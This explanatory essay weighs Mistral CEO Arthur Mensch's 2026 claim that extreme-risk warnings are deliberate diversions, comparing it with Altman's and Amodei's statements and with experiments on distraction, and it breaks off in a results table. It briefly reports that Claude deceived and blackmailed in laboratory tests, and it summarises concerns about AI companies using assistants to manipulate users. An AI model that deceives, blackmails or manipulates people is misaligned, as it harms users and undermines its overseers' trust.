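# Arthur Mensch's claim that warnings of existential AI risk are a distraction

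## What Mensch said in New Delhi

Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral AI, a French company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots. On 20 February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi, the newspaper Le Monde and the radio station France Inter interviewed him about the extreme risks that the heads of two American competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had been warning of. Mensch answered that such warnings were "mostly distraction tactics". He said the real risk in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote.

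People who build AI have argued for years over whether it could destroy humanity. In that debate, "existential risk" means the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. The term in Mensch's interview, "extreme risk", also includes catastrophes that humanity would probably survive, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help.

Critics of the warnings often argue that talk of extinction takes attention away from present or near-term harms. Someone can accept this distraction argument and still believe that Altman and Amodei are sincere. Mensch made the stronger charge that the diversion was deliberate.

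### The wording of the answer

Le Monde's English-language account, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (2026), put two recent statements behind the question. Altman had used the summit to propose an international body for AI, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear programmes. Amodei had published a long essay in January on the dangers of advanced AI, biological weapons among them. Mensch's reply ran to a handful of sentences and contains four claims, which he made in roughly this order:

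- The influence claim: the real risk "in the near future" is "massive influence on how people think and how they vote".
- The ownership claim: the tools for swaying people on that scale belong to "the very people who are talking about extreme risks".
- The science-fiction claim: "Those extreme risks are still science fiction."
- The motive claim: "So these speeches are largely diversions, very deliberately crafted."

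Mensch hedged three of the four claims, which changes what would count as evidence against them. "Mostly" and "largely" leave room for some honest warnings, so one sincere warner does not refute him. With "still", he asserted the science-fiction claim only as of February 2026 and did not say it would always hold. "In the near future" limits the influence claim in the same way, although he gave no number of years. That omission is awkward because Altman had said at the same summit that "true superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within "a couple of years", which most people would consider the near future.

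The ownership claim has no hedge at all.

Le Monde's headline described the warnings as "often" distraction tactics, whereas Mensch had said "mostly". The headline's wording is milder, because something can happen often without happening most of the time. The headline also left out the danger that Mensch thought was real and the time limit he put on it. Anyone who read only the headline would see that he dismissed one risk, but not that he put another in its place. The difference between "distraction tactics" and "diversions" deserves little weight, since Mensch presumably spoke French to the two French outlets and both phrases may well translate the same word.

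### Mistral and the companies Mensch criticised

Mensch founded Mistral on 28 April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. According to the official record of the Assemblée nationale, he told a French parliamentary hearing in 2026 that all three had worked for large American companies and had left convinced that AI was becoming an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. They set up Mistral, with about fifteen people, to counter this, so his complaint about concentrated power dates back to the company's founding.

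Mistral is known largely for releasing models with open weights. A language model consists mainly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Mensch and most journalists call this "open source", though strictly that term also requires the training code and some account of the data. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to their leading models and keep the weights private.

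A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back or see what people do with them. People who worry about biological weapons see this as a reason for caution, while those who worry about a few gatekeepers deciding what the public reads see it as close to a solution. Mensch's ranking of AI risks therefore favored his own company's business model over its competitors', whether or not he meant it to.

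Mistral was much smaller than OpenAI at the time of the summit, valued at nearly €12 billion against more than $850 billion, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion in a round led by Samsung Electronics, according to *Arthur Mensch*, a profile in the interview database CEOInterviews.AI. In October it presented Mistral Large 4, a model of 1,000 billion parameters nicknamed "Le Chonk". Lellouche (2026), in *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA*, described it as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and as a comeback for a company that critics had long said was falling behind its American and Chinese competitors.

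### The summit and the keynote

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series that began with fears about safety. The British government convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration acknowledging the risks of frontier AI. Companies made voluntary commitments at the Seoul meeting in 2024, and the hosts of the 2025 Paris meeting billed it as an "Action Summit". India, the first host from the Global South, wanted to discuss how AI could help development. European Business Magazine described this as a shift from safety and governance to real-world impact.

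Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, reported that the New Delhi summit drew tens of thousands of delegates from over a hundred countries, with Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the guest list. The final declaration had seven "chakras", or pillars, with aims such as democratising AI resources. The French AI safety centre CeSIA responded with a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

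Mensch accused his competitors of steering attention towards extreme risk at a meeting whose hosts had already chosen to focus on other subjects. Their choice is some evidence of what governments were paying attention to in February 2026, and it suggests that if the warnings were a diversion, they were not working very well on this audience. It is not evidence of what Altman or Amodei intended.

Mensch gave a keynote on Thursday 19 February, the day before the interview. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand's *SPECIAL FT WIRE EDITION* quotes his opening, in which he set aside the scale and speed that other speakers liked to discuss. He wanted to ask "who is in control of AI deployment, who benefits from it", and how AI could serve the many. He went on to warn, in the part most reporters picked up, that AI was already suffering from too much concentration of power. He did not want a world in which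 "three or four enormous companies" own both the making of AI and its deployment.

Reporters disagree about how that sentence ended. In European Business Magazine's version, the companies would own "access to information", but in *Global CEOs emphasise autonomy, mass empowerment in AI ecosystem* (2026), a report from the same day by the Indian news agency IANS, they would own "access to intelligence". A company that owns access to information can shape what voters believe, which is the danger Mensch named in the interview a day later. Ownership of access to intelligence raises economic and foreign policy concerns, because the owner can charge rent on it or cut a customer off.

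Most of the keynote was about the second worry. Mensch argued that countries which run their economies on foreign AI give up sovereignty. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral's Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty* quotes him as saying that everyone who runs AI "should have access to the on and off button". He feared that an American supplier would cut off a European or Indian customer's access. Researchers who study extreme risk also talk about off switches, but they mean the ability of humans to stop an AI system that behaves dangerously.

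His remedies were open-source models, local infrastructure, support for many languages and public investment. He repeated the theme in the session for national leaders, warning that AI could concentrate market power and produce "extractive economies", according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*. Mistral sells what he recommended. European Business Magazine called the speech self-interested but added, fairly, that self-interest does not make an argument wrong.

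### "Information oligopoly" and "thought control instruments"

Le Monde noted that Mensch had earlier warned of an "information oligopoly" built on assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. He had called such assistants potential "thought control instruments" and spoken of attempts to manipulate elections. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), published a month before the summit, describes a talk he gave to engineering students at the school, where he had once studied, that shows the reasoning behind these phrases.

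Mensch began with search engines, saying that Google had established a 95% monopoly over how people around the world reach information. He said AI assistants were now taking over that role and younger generations would depend on them even more. He saw this as a change in kind because people feel empathy for these systems. A search engine gives users links to choose from, while an assistant converses fluently with somebody who may have come to like it. Mensch said such systems' power of influence was "ten times greater than that of social networks".

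The last step concerns ownership. If two entities owned the portals through which people get their information, he told the students, they would have an "excessive power to control thought", which democracy could not survive in any healthy form. (He said two in January and "three or four" in February. The exact number does not seem to matter to the argument.)

Thought control in this sense requires only a product that many people trust and few companies make, and an owner willing to tilt the answers. It doesn't require secret technology or a machine with aims of its own. Newspapers and broadcasters raise the same problem, and democracies have long had rules against one proprietor owning too many of them. Mensch added the estimate that an assistant persuades far better than earlier media, but he gave the students no measurement to support the factor of ten. It is also unclear what the factor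 applies to. It could be the change in one person's opinion after one conversation, the number of people within reach, or the difficulty people have in noticing that someone is trying to persuade them. An experiment could test the first fairly directly, but the other two depend on how people use the products.

Owning a portal is also different from using it to swing votes. A company could hold a dangerous amount of power for decades without exercising it, as Mensch's own example of Google perhaps shows. He can reasonably answer that a democracy should not have to rely on a company's restraint, but then his claim about influence is as much about what could happen as about what is happening.

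### Mensch's views before 2026

In November 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, Mensch objected to a proposal to regulate general-purpose models themselves. Willison (2023) preserved his statement, which compared a model to an engine and to the programming language C. Criminals write malicious software in C, Mensch said, and governments respond by banning the software, not by regulating the language. He described language models as just a more abstract way to program a computer and said that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework."

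In April 2024, Mensch spoke about the people who expect AI to overtake humans. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs tasks as well as people do, or better. Fortune (2024) reported that, in an interview with the New York Times, Mensch called the industry's fascination with AGI "very religious", described talk of AGI as talk about "creating God", and said that he did not believe in AGI.

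In 2025 Mensch had a more everyday worry, that people who relied on AI would grow lazy. He returned to the subject at École Polytechnique in January 2026, telling students that working without a computer was still important for learning to reason. In the same talk he said that nobody yet knew how to build systems that understand humans, interact with the real world, or grasp the physics of materials. He called it "a little too simplistic" to think that generative AI would solve all the world's problems.

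These remarks are mostly consistent. Mensch sees AI as a powerful tool with large gaps in its abilities, and he looks for danger in people, either the owners who control it or the users who stop thinking. On that view, fearing that a machine will slip out of human control is odd, much like fearing a programming language.

Mensch's comparison with C is hard to reconcile with his later warning about thought control. People don't feel empathy for C, and it doesn't have ten times Facebook's power of influence. Mensch could reply that ChatGPT is an application built on top of a model, so rules for assistants would be rules about use, which he accepted in 2023. But whoever trains a model decides a good deal about how it will answer political questions before anyone builds an application on it, which makes the engine hard to separate from its use.

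The other tension concerns the interview's central claim. In 2024 Mensch described his competitors' talk of building AGI as a "very religious" fascination, which suggests they were sincere. In 2026 he described their warnings as diversions, "very deliberately crafted". These explanations could both be true of different people, or of the same person at different times, and talk of building AGI is not quite the same as talk of its dangers. Still, someone who sincerely expects to create a god has an obvious reason to fear it, and that fear would explain his public warnings without a distraction strategy.

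### How the four claims stand apart

Mensch argued that the extreme risks are science fiction and that the people who talk about them own the tools of influence, so the talk is a diversion. Any one of these claims could be false without making the others false, and each needs to be checked against different kinds of evidence.

The influence claim requires three things to be true. Chatbots must be able to change political opinions by an amount that lasts until people vote. Enough voters must talk to them about politics. And chatbots must move opinions mostly in one direction, since moving half their users left and half right would change many minds without changing the election result. Experiments that randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot or not can settle the first point. The other two require studies of real elections and of how chatbots answer.

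Mass influence could be a serious near-term danger whether or not extreme risks are fiction. A chatbot could tip a close election in the same year that another model helped a terrorist with a pathogen. But Mensch called mass influence *the* real risk, not *a* real risk. It can be the one that counts only if the other risks are remote or small, and to support that he needs the claim that they are science fiction.

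"Science fiction" is most usefully read as the claim that no system that exists now or will exist soon could do what the warnings describe. It could also mean that the catastrophe has not happened, which is trivially true, or that it can never happen, but Mensch's own "still" counts against that last reading. Evidence relevant to the first reading includes tests of whether models give real help with weapons, and cases in which AI agents, models that take actions with software tools over many steps, do harmful things that nobody asked them to do. Such cases would show only parts of the danger, so how much weight people give them will depend on how hard they think the remaining parts are.

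It is also unclear how much Mensch meant to dismiss as science fiction. Le Monde explained the extreme risks as scenarios in which AI could wipe out humanity, but the question to Mensch had also mentioned biological weapons. A person who builds a weapon with AI's help is misusing a tool, which is the kind of danger Mensch took seriously in 2023 when he wrote about malicious software. He could find the idea of a rebellious superintelligence absurd and still think it quite possible that a terrorist would use AI to build a weapon. His answer, as Le Monde printed it, did not separate the two risks.

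The claim also contradicts the warnings less directly than it first seems to. Altman and Amodei were mostly talking about systems they expected within a few years, which could be fiction in February 2026 and still be products by 2028. To undercut the warnings, Mensch would have to say that these systems are too far off to be worth preparing for, and other people at the summit did say roughly that. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in New Delhi that machines would eventually surpass humans in all areas, but "possibly not" in his own lifetime, as O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported. His case was about what today's language models cannot do, and one can accept all of it without supposing that anybody is lying.

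Of the four, the ownership claim is the easiest to check, and on its face it is largely right, since Altman warns about superintelligence and his company runs ChatGPT. Its scope is less clear. Mensch's main example of a company that controls access to information was Google, but the question he was answering named only OpenAI and Anthropic. His own company, Mistral, also makes language models, and he either doesn't talk about extreme risks or does so only to dismiss them. Open weights also make the tools available to anyone with enough computing power, including propagandists. The claim doesn't establish intent, because people who own the tools may warn about them out of knowledge, as an oil executive might warn about refinery fires.

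The remaining claim, about motive, is the most serious and the hardest to prove. Whether the warnings are correct would not settle it, since people make honest mistakes and a company can exploit a real danger. Even proof that the warnings draw attention away from elections would establish only an effect. Evidence of motive would have to come from whether the people concerned said the same things before they had companies to protect, whether they keep saying them when it costs them money, what they write in private, and whether they stay silent about the harm they are supposedly distracting the public from.

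At the same summit in New Delhi, Altman said that concentrating AI power in one company or country "could lead to ruin", a danger very close to the one Mensch described in his keynote. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that talk of superintelligence exists to keep concentrated power off the agenda. But it is only weak evidence, because Altman's answer to the danger was broad access to AI, which OpenAI sells, and because he was talking about power in general, not votes specifically.

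Mensch has also given different accounts of the motive behind the warnings. In February he said they hid chatbots' influence on voters. By June he was calling them a "marketing of fear" that OpenAI and Anthropic used to seek rules that would stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In September he called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence", as Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). A company could have all three motives at once, but they predict different behaviour. A firm that wants to hide its influence over voters should avoid attention from regulators, while a firm that wants rules to keep out competitors should seek it.

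## The warnings from Altman and Amodei

Someone who wanted to keep chatbots' political influence out of public debate would presumably avoid the subject, so what Altman and Amodei said is one test of Mensch's claim about their motives. Both spoke at the summit on 19 February, the day before Mensch's interview. Amodei's January essay fits Mensch's charge much worse than the two speeches do.

### Altman's speech

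Altman forecast only "early versions" of superintelligence within a couple of years, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He called this an extraordinary statement and said OpenAI could be wrong. He described a superintelligence as something that would, at some point in its development, run a major company better than any executive, including himself, and do better research than the best scientists. The early versions would not necessarily do either.

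Altman spent one sentence of the speech on the technical problem of building safe systems, then moved to what people might do with AI. His main example was biology. He said capable models would be free to download and could help people create new pathogens, so the whole of society needed to prepare a defence. He also listed things that nobody yet knew how to think about, such as a superintelligence aligned with a dictator, or new kinds of war between countries that use AI. He said very little about machines turning on people, and did not say that AI might kill everyone.

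Besides warning that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin, he said that some people would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", and that the world should refuse the trade. In his view, AI companies envisioned either unilateral control or decentralised power. Sharing control means that some things will go wrong, but he thought this worth accepting to avoid the enormous failure of a permanent totalitarian regime. He dwelt on a political catastrophe, in which AI stays under human control but too few people share that control.

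Near the end, Altman made the proposal that Le Monde later put to Mensch. He said the world "may need something like the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, to coordinate countries' handling of AI, and that the body must be able to respond quickly when circumstances change. The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* reported the same proposal. Altman gave no further details, such as whether the body would inspect data centres, license the training of new models or have the power to stop anything.

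The International Atomic Energy Agency writes international safety standards and sends out missions to assess and inspect. CeSIA, a French centre, thought an AI agency closely modelled on it could apply some of these methods to data centres. Governments could then agree on red lines for AI and verify that companies respect them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had supported the idea of such an agency in 2023. Altman may have wanted something that strong, but "coordination" and a "quick response" could also describe a committee with no power to inspect.

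### Amodei's remarks at the summit

Amodei spoke for about five minutes that morning. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he predicted that AI models would surpass most humans at most mental tasks within "a small number of years". He listed the dangers in one sentence: the autonomous behaviour of AI models, "their potential for misuse by individuals and governments", and the loss of jobs.

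Amodei offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, and said Anthropic would share data with the Indian government on how AI affects employment. Much of the rest of his remarks was about business and charity. Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru, hired a managing director for India and announced a partnership with Infosys, a large Indian technology company.

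### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei had set out the same worries in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words that he published on 26 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

The essay is about what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He organises the risks by asking the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027 and that a national security adviser has to decide what to worry about.

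Amodei says at the start that he does not claim any of the dangers is certain or even likely. He also complains that in 2023 and 2024 the loudest people warning about AI used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and made a backlash inevitable. Mensch shares this complaint about tone and has used both comparisons against his American competitors.

The first class of risk is that the country of geniuses might have aims of its own. Amodei rejects the older argument that any capable AI will inevitably seek power, saying its proponents mistake a vague story about incentives for a proof. He argues from weaker assumptions that training a model, which is more like growing something than building it, produces behaviour that nobody intended. Some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. He thinks this combination could threaten humanity if the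 system is capable enough and hard enough to control. Anthropic's model Claude had already engaged in deception and blackmail in the company's laboratory tests.

He proposes training models on a written statement of values, then examining their internal workings to check whether the training worked. He also says companies should monitor their models in use and publish the problems they find. Since some companies won't do this voluntarily, he wants laws that require it, starting with transparency rules like those California and New York have passed. Those laws exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million, so they apply to Anthropic but not to small competitors.

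In the second class, misuse for destruction, the machines obey their users. The people able to make a plague today are mostly highly trained scientists who have careers to lose and rarely want to make one. Amodei fears that AI could give a "disturbed loner" the skill of a trained virologist by guiding him through the work step by step over weeks or months. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The objection he respects most is that such people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He thinks their impatience is too flimsy a safeguard to rely on, because one exception would be enough for an attack.

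His first defence is filters that detect and block dangerous answers, which for some models add close to 5% to the cost of running them. Companies could save money by dropping the filters, so he expects governments will eventually have to require them. He also supports requiring firms that make DNA on request to screen orders, along with faster vaccines and better air purification, but he expects less from these measures because a pathogen spreads faster than people can organise a response.

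The third class is misuse for seizing power, which Amodei writes should probably worry people "substantially more" than destruction by small groups. He names four tools: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, a check that AI would remove. Amodei would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and would give democracies AI for their defence, within limits. Domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda are "bright red lines" that he thinks no democracy should cross.

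Economic disruption comes fourth. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He expects workers to adapt less easily than in the past because AI is improving at most kinds of mental work at once, so someone who loses a job in finance cannot simply move to law. His second economic worry is about democracy. Ordinary citizens have political leverage partly because the economy depends on them, and if that changes, a few very rich people could steer governments. He thought this might already be starting, and cited technology companies' reluctance to criticise the American government. He wants better data on jobs, more philanthropy and progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular.

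The last class covers indirect effects, such as rapid changes to human biology and the loss of a sense of purpose. Amodei's remedies are least developed here. He hopes developers can build models that serve their users' long-term interests, and that trustworthy AI will help with the rest.

### Propaganda and the power of AI companies

Amodei discusses Mensch's subject in the third class. His passage on propaganda starts with people who develop delusions in long conversations with chatbots and people who treat one as a girlfriend. He takes these as signs that existing models can have a powerful psychological influence. He writes that a far more capable assistant that knew someone for years would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He thinks such an assistant would be a much more powerful channel for Chinese propaganda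 than TikTok.

Mensch had made much the same argument to students at École Polytechnique a week or two earlier, and Amodei gave no measurement for it either.

Amodei then ranks the actors who might use such tools. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that lead in AI, and then by undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies are fourth, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" to write as the head of one. They have the computers, the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so it would be illegal or very suspicious for them to build much of what an AI autocracy needs. But he writes that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base", and that the public should be alert to this risk. He wants much more scrutiny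 of how AI companies govern themselves, and suggests that they publicly promise not to use their products to manipulate opinion in their own favour.

One version of the danger in the fifth class could arise without anyone intending harm. Ordinary business incentives and choices that users nominally make for themselves could lead people to become addicted to AI or let it tell them what to do and say all day.

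Amodei writes about loyalty and dissent under a repressive government and, unlike Mensch, does not discuss campaigns or ballots. He attributes the full effect to future systems, whereas Mensch was talking about assistants much like those already in use. He also considers three kinds of government a bigger problem than the companies, which Mensch saw as the main problem.

### What the three texts leave out

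Amodei's essay is very hard to reconcile with the motive claim, that such warnings are meant to divert attention from AI companies' hold over their users. He published it twenty-five days before Mensch's interview, and in it he said something close to both the influence claim and the ownership claim about his own industry. He even argued that mass propaganda with powerful AI should, in some cases, count as a crime against humanity.

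Mensch could answer that a warning can distract people through what it emphasizes. Amodei gives propaganda one paragraph in 20,000 words, and the AI companies' own power little more. Both come after rogue AI and biological weapons, and the Chinese Communist Party comes before any American company. This objection has some merit, but any long list has items near the end, and nobody can say how much space an honest author would have given them. Amodei also said outright that he worried more about the category of risks that includes propaganda than about biological weapons.

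Amodei's remarks at the New Delhi summit support Mensch better. In January he had listed AI companies among those who might abuse the technology, but at the summit, in front of politicians who could regulate such companies, he mentioned misuse only by "individuals and governments". We would expect that kind of omission if Mensch were right. But Amodei had only five minutes, and he didn't name biological weapons either. He spent less time on all the dangers together than on Anthropic's plans for India, so he hardly used the extreme risks that Mensch calls a distraction.

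Altman's speech only partly fits Mensch's charge. As the charge would predict, Altman said nothing about elections, persuasion or how ChatGPT answers political questions. He did tell the audience that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week and that over a third of them were students, according to Digital Watch. The ownership claim is about this kind of reach, which Altman presented as good news. But he also made political power one of his main subjects, warning about its concentration mainly in terms of who would control a future superintelligence. That would be odd if he were trying to distract people from the subject of political power.

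These omissions deserve less weight than the passages in the essay. People leave most subjects out of a short speech, usually for lack of time. Somebody running a diversion, though, would have had good reason to cut those passages from the essay. Mensch may have been thinking only of the summit, since Le Monde's English version has him calling "these speeches" diversions. But if he used the French word *discours*, he could have meant such talk in general.

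### Naming a risk without giving up the power

Mensch's best reply is that warning of a danger requires little sacrifice, since a chief executive can write 20,000 words against concentrated power without giving up any of his own. Quartz read Amodei's essay partly in this way, as a "positioning statement" in which he describes a gold rush he is helping to lead and presents Anthropic as the one company openly worrying about it.

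The texts give this reply considerable support. Altman said that people need "agency and power" as well as tools, but he did not offer to give up any of OpenAI's control over ChatGPT. Amodei suggested that companies promise not to use their products as propaganda, but did not say in that passage that Anthropic had done so. He also called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian governments would carry on, though in September he called for a slowdown after all. His earlier argument suits Anthropic's interests, since if nobody can stop, Anthropic may as well be among the leaders.

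Amodei did accept some burdens on his company. It pays for the filters, and he supports transparency laws that bind it and wrote that special taxes on AI companies might be justified. But none of this would reduce Anthropic's control over what Claude tells users. Publishing the model's weights would, but it would also let anyone remove the protections against helping with biological weapons. That risk is a serious argument for keeping the weights private, which also protects Anthropic's business. Readers can't tell from the essay which consideration matters more to Amodei.

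The reply is strong, but it is a different accusation from the claim about motive. Someone who holds on to power while publicly deploring it is at worst a hypocrite, and does not need to hide the problem.

### What the warnings achieved

Other calls for international rules came from the same companies that week. CeSIA reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted an international dialogue and ideally a minimum set of standards shared by all countries. It also reported that Amodei thought a worldwide treaty with enforcement was possible, even one that China would sign. In January, he had called himself a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, though he saw some chance of it for biological weapons.

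Hassabis told the BBC, in an interview that MyJoyOnline republished, that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks". Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* reports that he named two kinds of risk to Bloomberg Television: bad actors who repurpose useful technology for harm, and increasingly autonomous systems that do things their designers did not intend. The first could include propaganda, but neither obviously covers the influence of a company like Google, which was Mensch's example.

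The American government refused on Friday 20 February, the day of Mensch's interview and one day after Altman's speech. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the US delegation. His reasons, given in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), partly resemble Mensch's. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He added that regulating in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control".

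Kratsios's remedy was nearly the opposite of Mensch's. He told other countries that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and offered to sell them American AI, with government financing to help them buy it. Mensch had spent his keynote warning them about depending on foreign suppliers. Both men evidently think that talk of extreme risk serves the wrong interests, but they disagree about whose interests those are.

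The refusal also makes Altman's proposal weaker evidence of sincerity. Kratsios noted that the administration had stated its position many times before, so Altman could have guessed that his own government would block a global agency. This doesn't prove he didn't want one, but he risked little by proposing a regulator that will probably never exist. By July, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis was proposing a US-led body, funded by industry and answerable to the US government, that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

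The summit's declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it, including the United States and China. The American endorsement did not contradict what Kratsios had said the day before, because the declaration is not binding. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and attaches a voluntary initiative to each of its seven pillars. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that leave room for innovation. They set up no agency or minimum standards.

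The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, already had the final declaration's section on security, word for word. Altman and Amodei spoke nine days later, so the section was not the delegates' answer to their speeches. CeSIA blamed the weak result partly on the American position. That position may well have shaped the negotiations, but Kratsios's speech came too late to change the wording. The Swiss government, which will host the next summit in 2027, has said it wants to return to governance.

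The New Delhi declaration does not mention superintelligence, engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape human control, which are the dangers Mensch dismissed. It also leaves out elections and mass persuasion, the danger he considered real.

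## Do extinction warnings draw attention from other harms?

Whatever Altman and Amodei intend, their warnings could draw attention away from other harms. That effect is easier to study than their motives because researchers can ask people what worries them, count newspaper articles and look at which laws legislators pass.

The effect also matters to the accusation that executives warn of extinction to divert attention. If these warnings don't make anyone worry less about other harms, then executives who use them as a diversion have relied on an ineffective tactic for years.

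Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the distraction argument runs roughly like this:

- The public, journalists and legislators can attend to only so many things.
- Talk of extinction takes up some of their attention.
- That attention comes at the expense of nearer harms from AI, such as biased software, lost jobs and manipulated voters.
- Therefore people notice the nearer harms less, and do less about them, than if nobody talked about extinction.

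Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited or that extinction warnings take some of it, but people disagree about where that attention comes from. It may come from subjects unrelated to AI, and someone who first hears about AI through a story on extinction may go on to read about its other harms.

### The 2023 statement and the replies to it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The center evidently thought extinction was the neglected subject, since in a short preamble it acknowledged many "important and urgent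 risks from AI" but said that people found the most severe ones hard to talk about.

Two weeks before the statement came out, after Hinton left Google to speak about AI's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute were already asking readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on the problems of today. Mensch also compared the warnings to science fiction nearly three years later.

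Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied to the statement within a day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They asked whether extinction by AI was as pressing as an ongoing pandemic, a war that made nuclear conflict imminent, or climate change. The three wrote that if the industry leaders who signed really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. A signatory who expected the danger to come from later systems could keep the data centres running without contradiction.

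In June the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise the editorial's two main complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that talk of doom feeds a race between nations, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both complaints are about money and influence, and either could be right even if ordinary readers had enough attention for both extinction warnings and other harms.

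Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender went further in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by management software, and warned the public not to "fall for this maneuver". Like Mensch, they alleged that the distraction was deliberate. But any AI company's products, including Mistral's, could cause most of the harms they listed, whereas Mensch named only the influence of a few large assistants. Unlike Mensch, critics like Hanna and Bender also had no model to sell, although they compete with extinction researchers for grants and press coverage.

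Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people could take the doomsday risks seriously and talk about present harms too. In 2023, neither side of the debate had much evidence about how the warnings affected people's concerns.

### Three experiments on what readers worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three studies with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They recruited different people for each study: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

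Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

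Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. They realised that this wording mixed up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

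The table shows the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would appear true by chance. Researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

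| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
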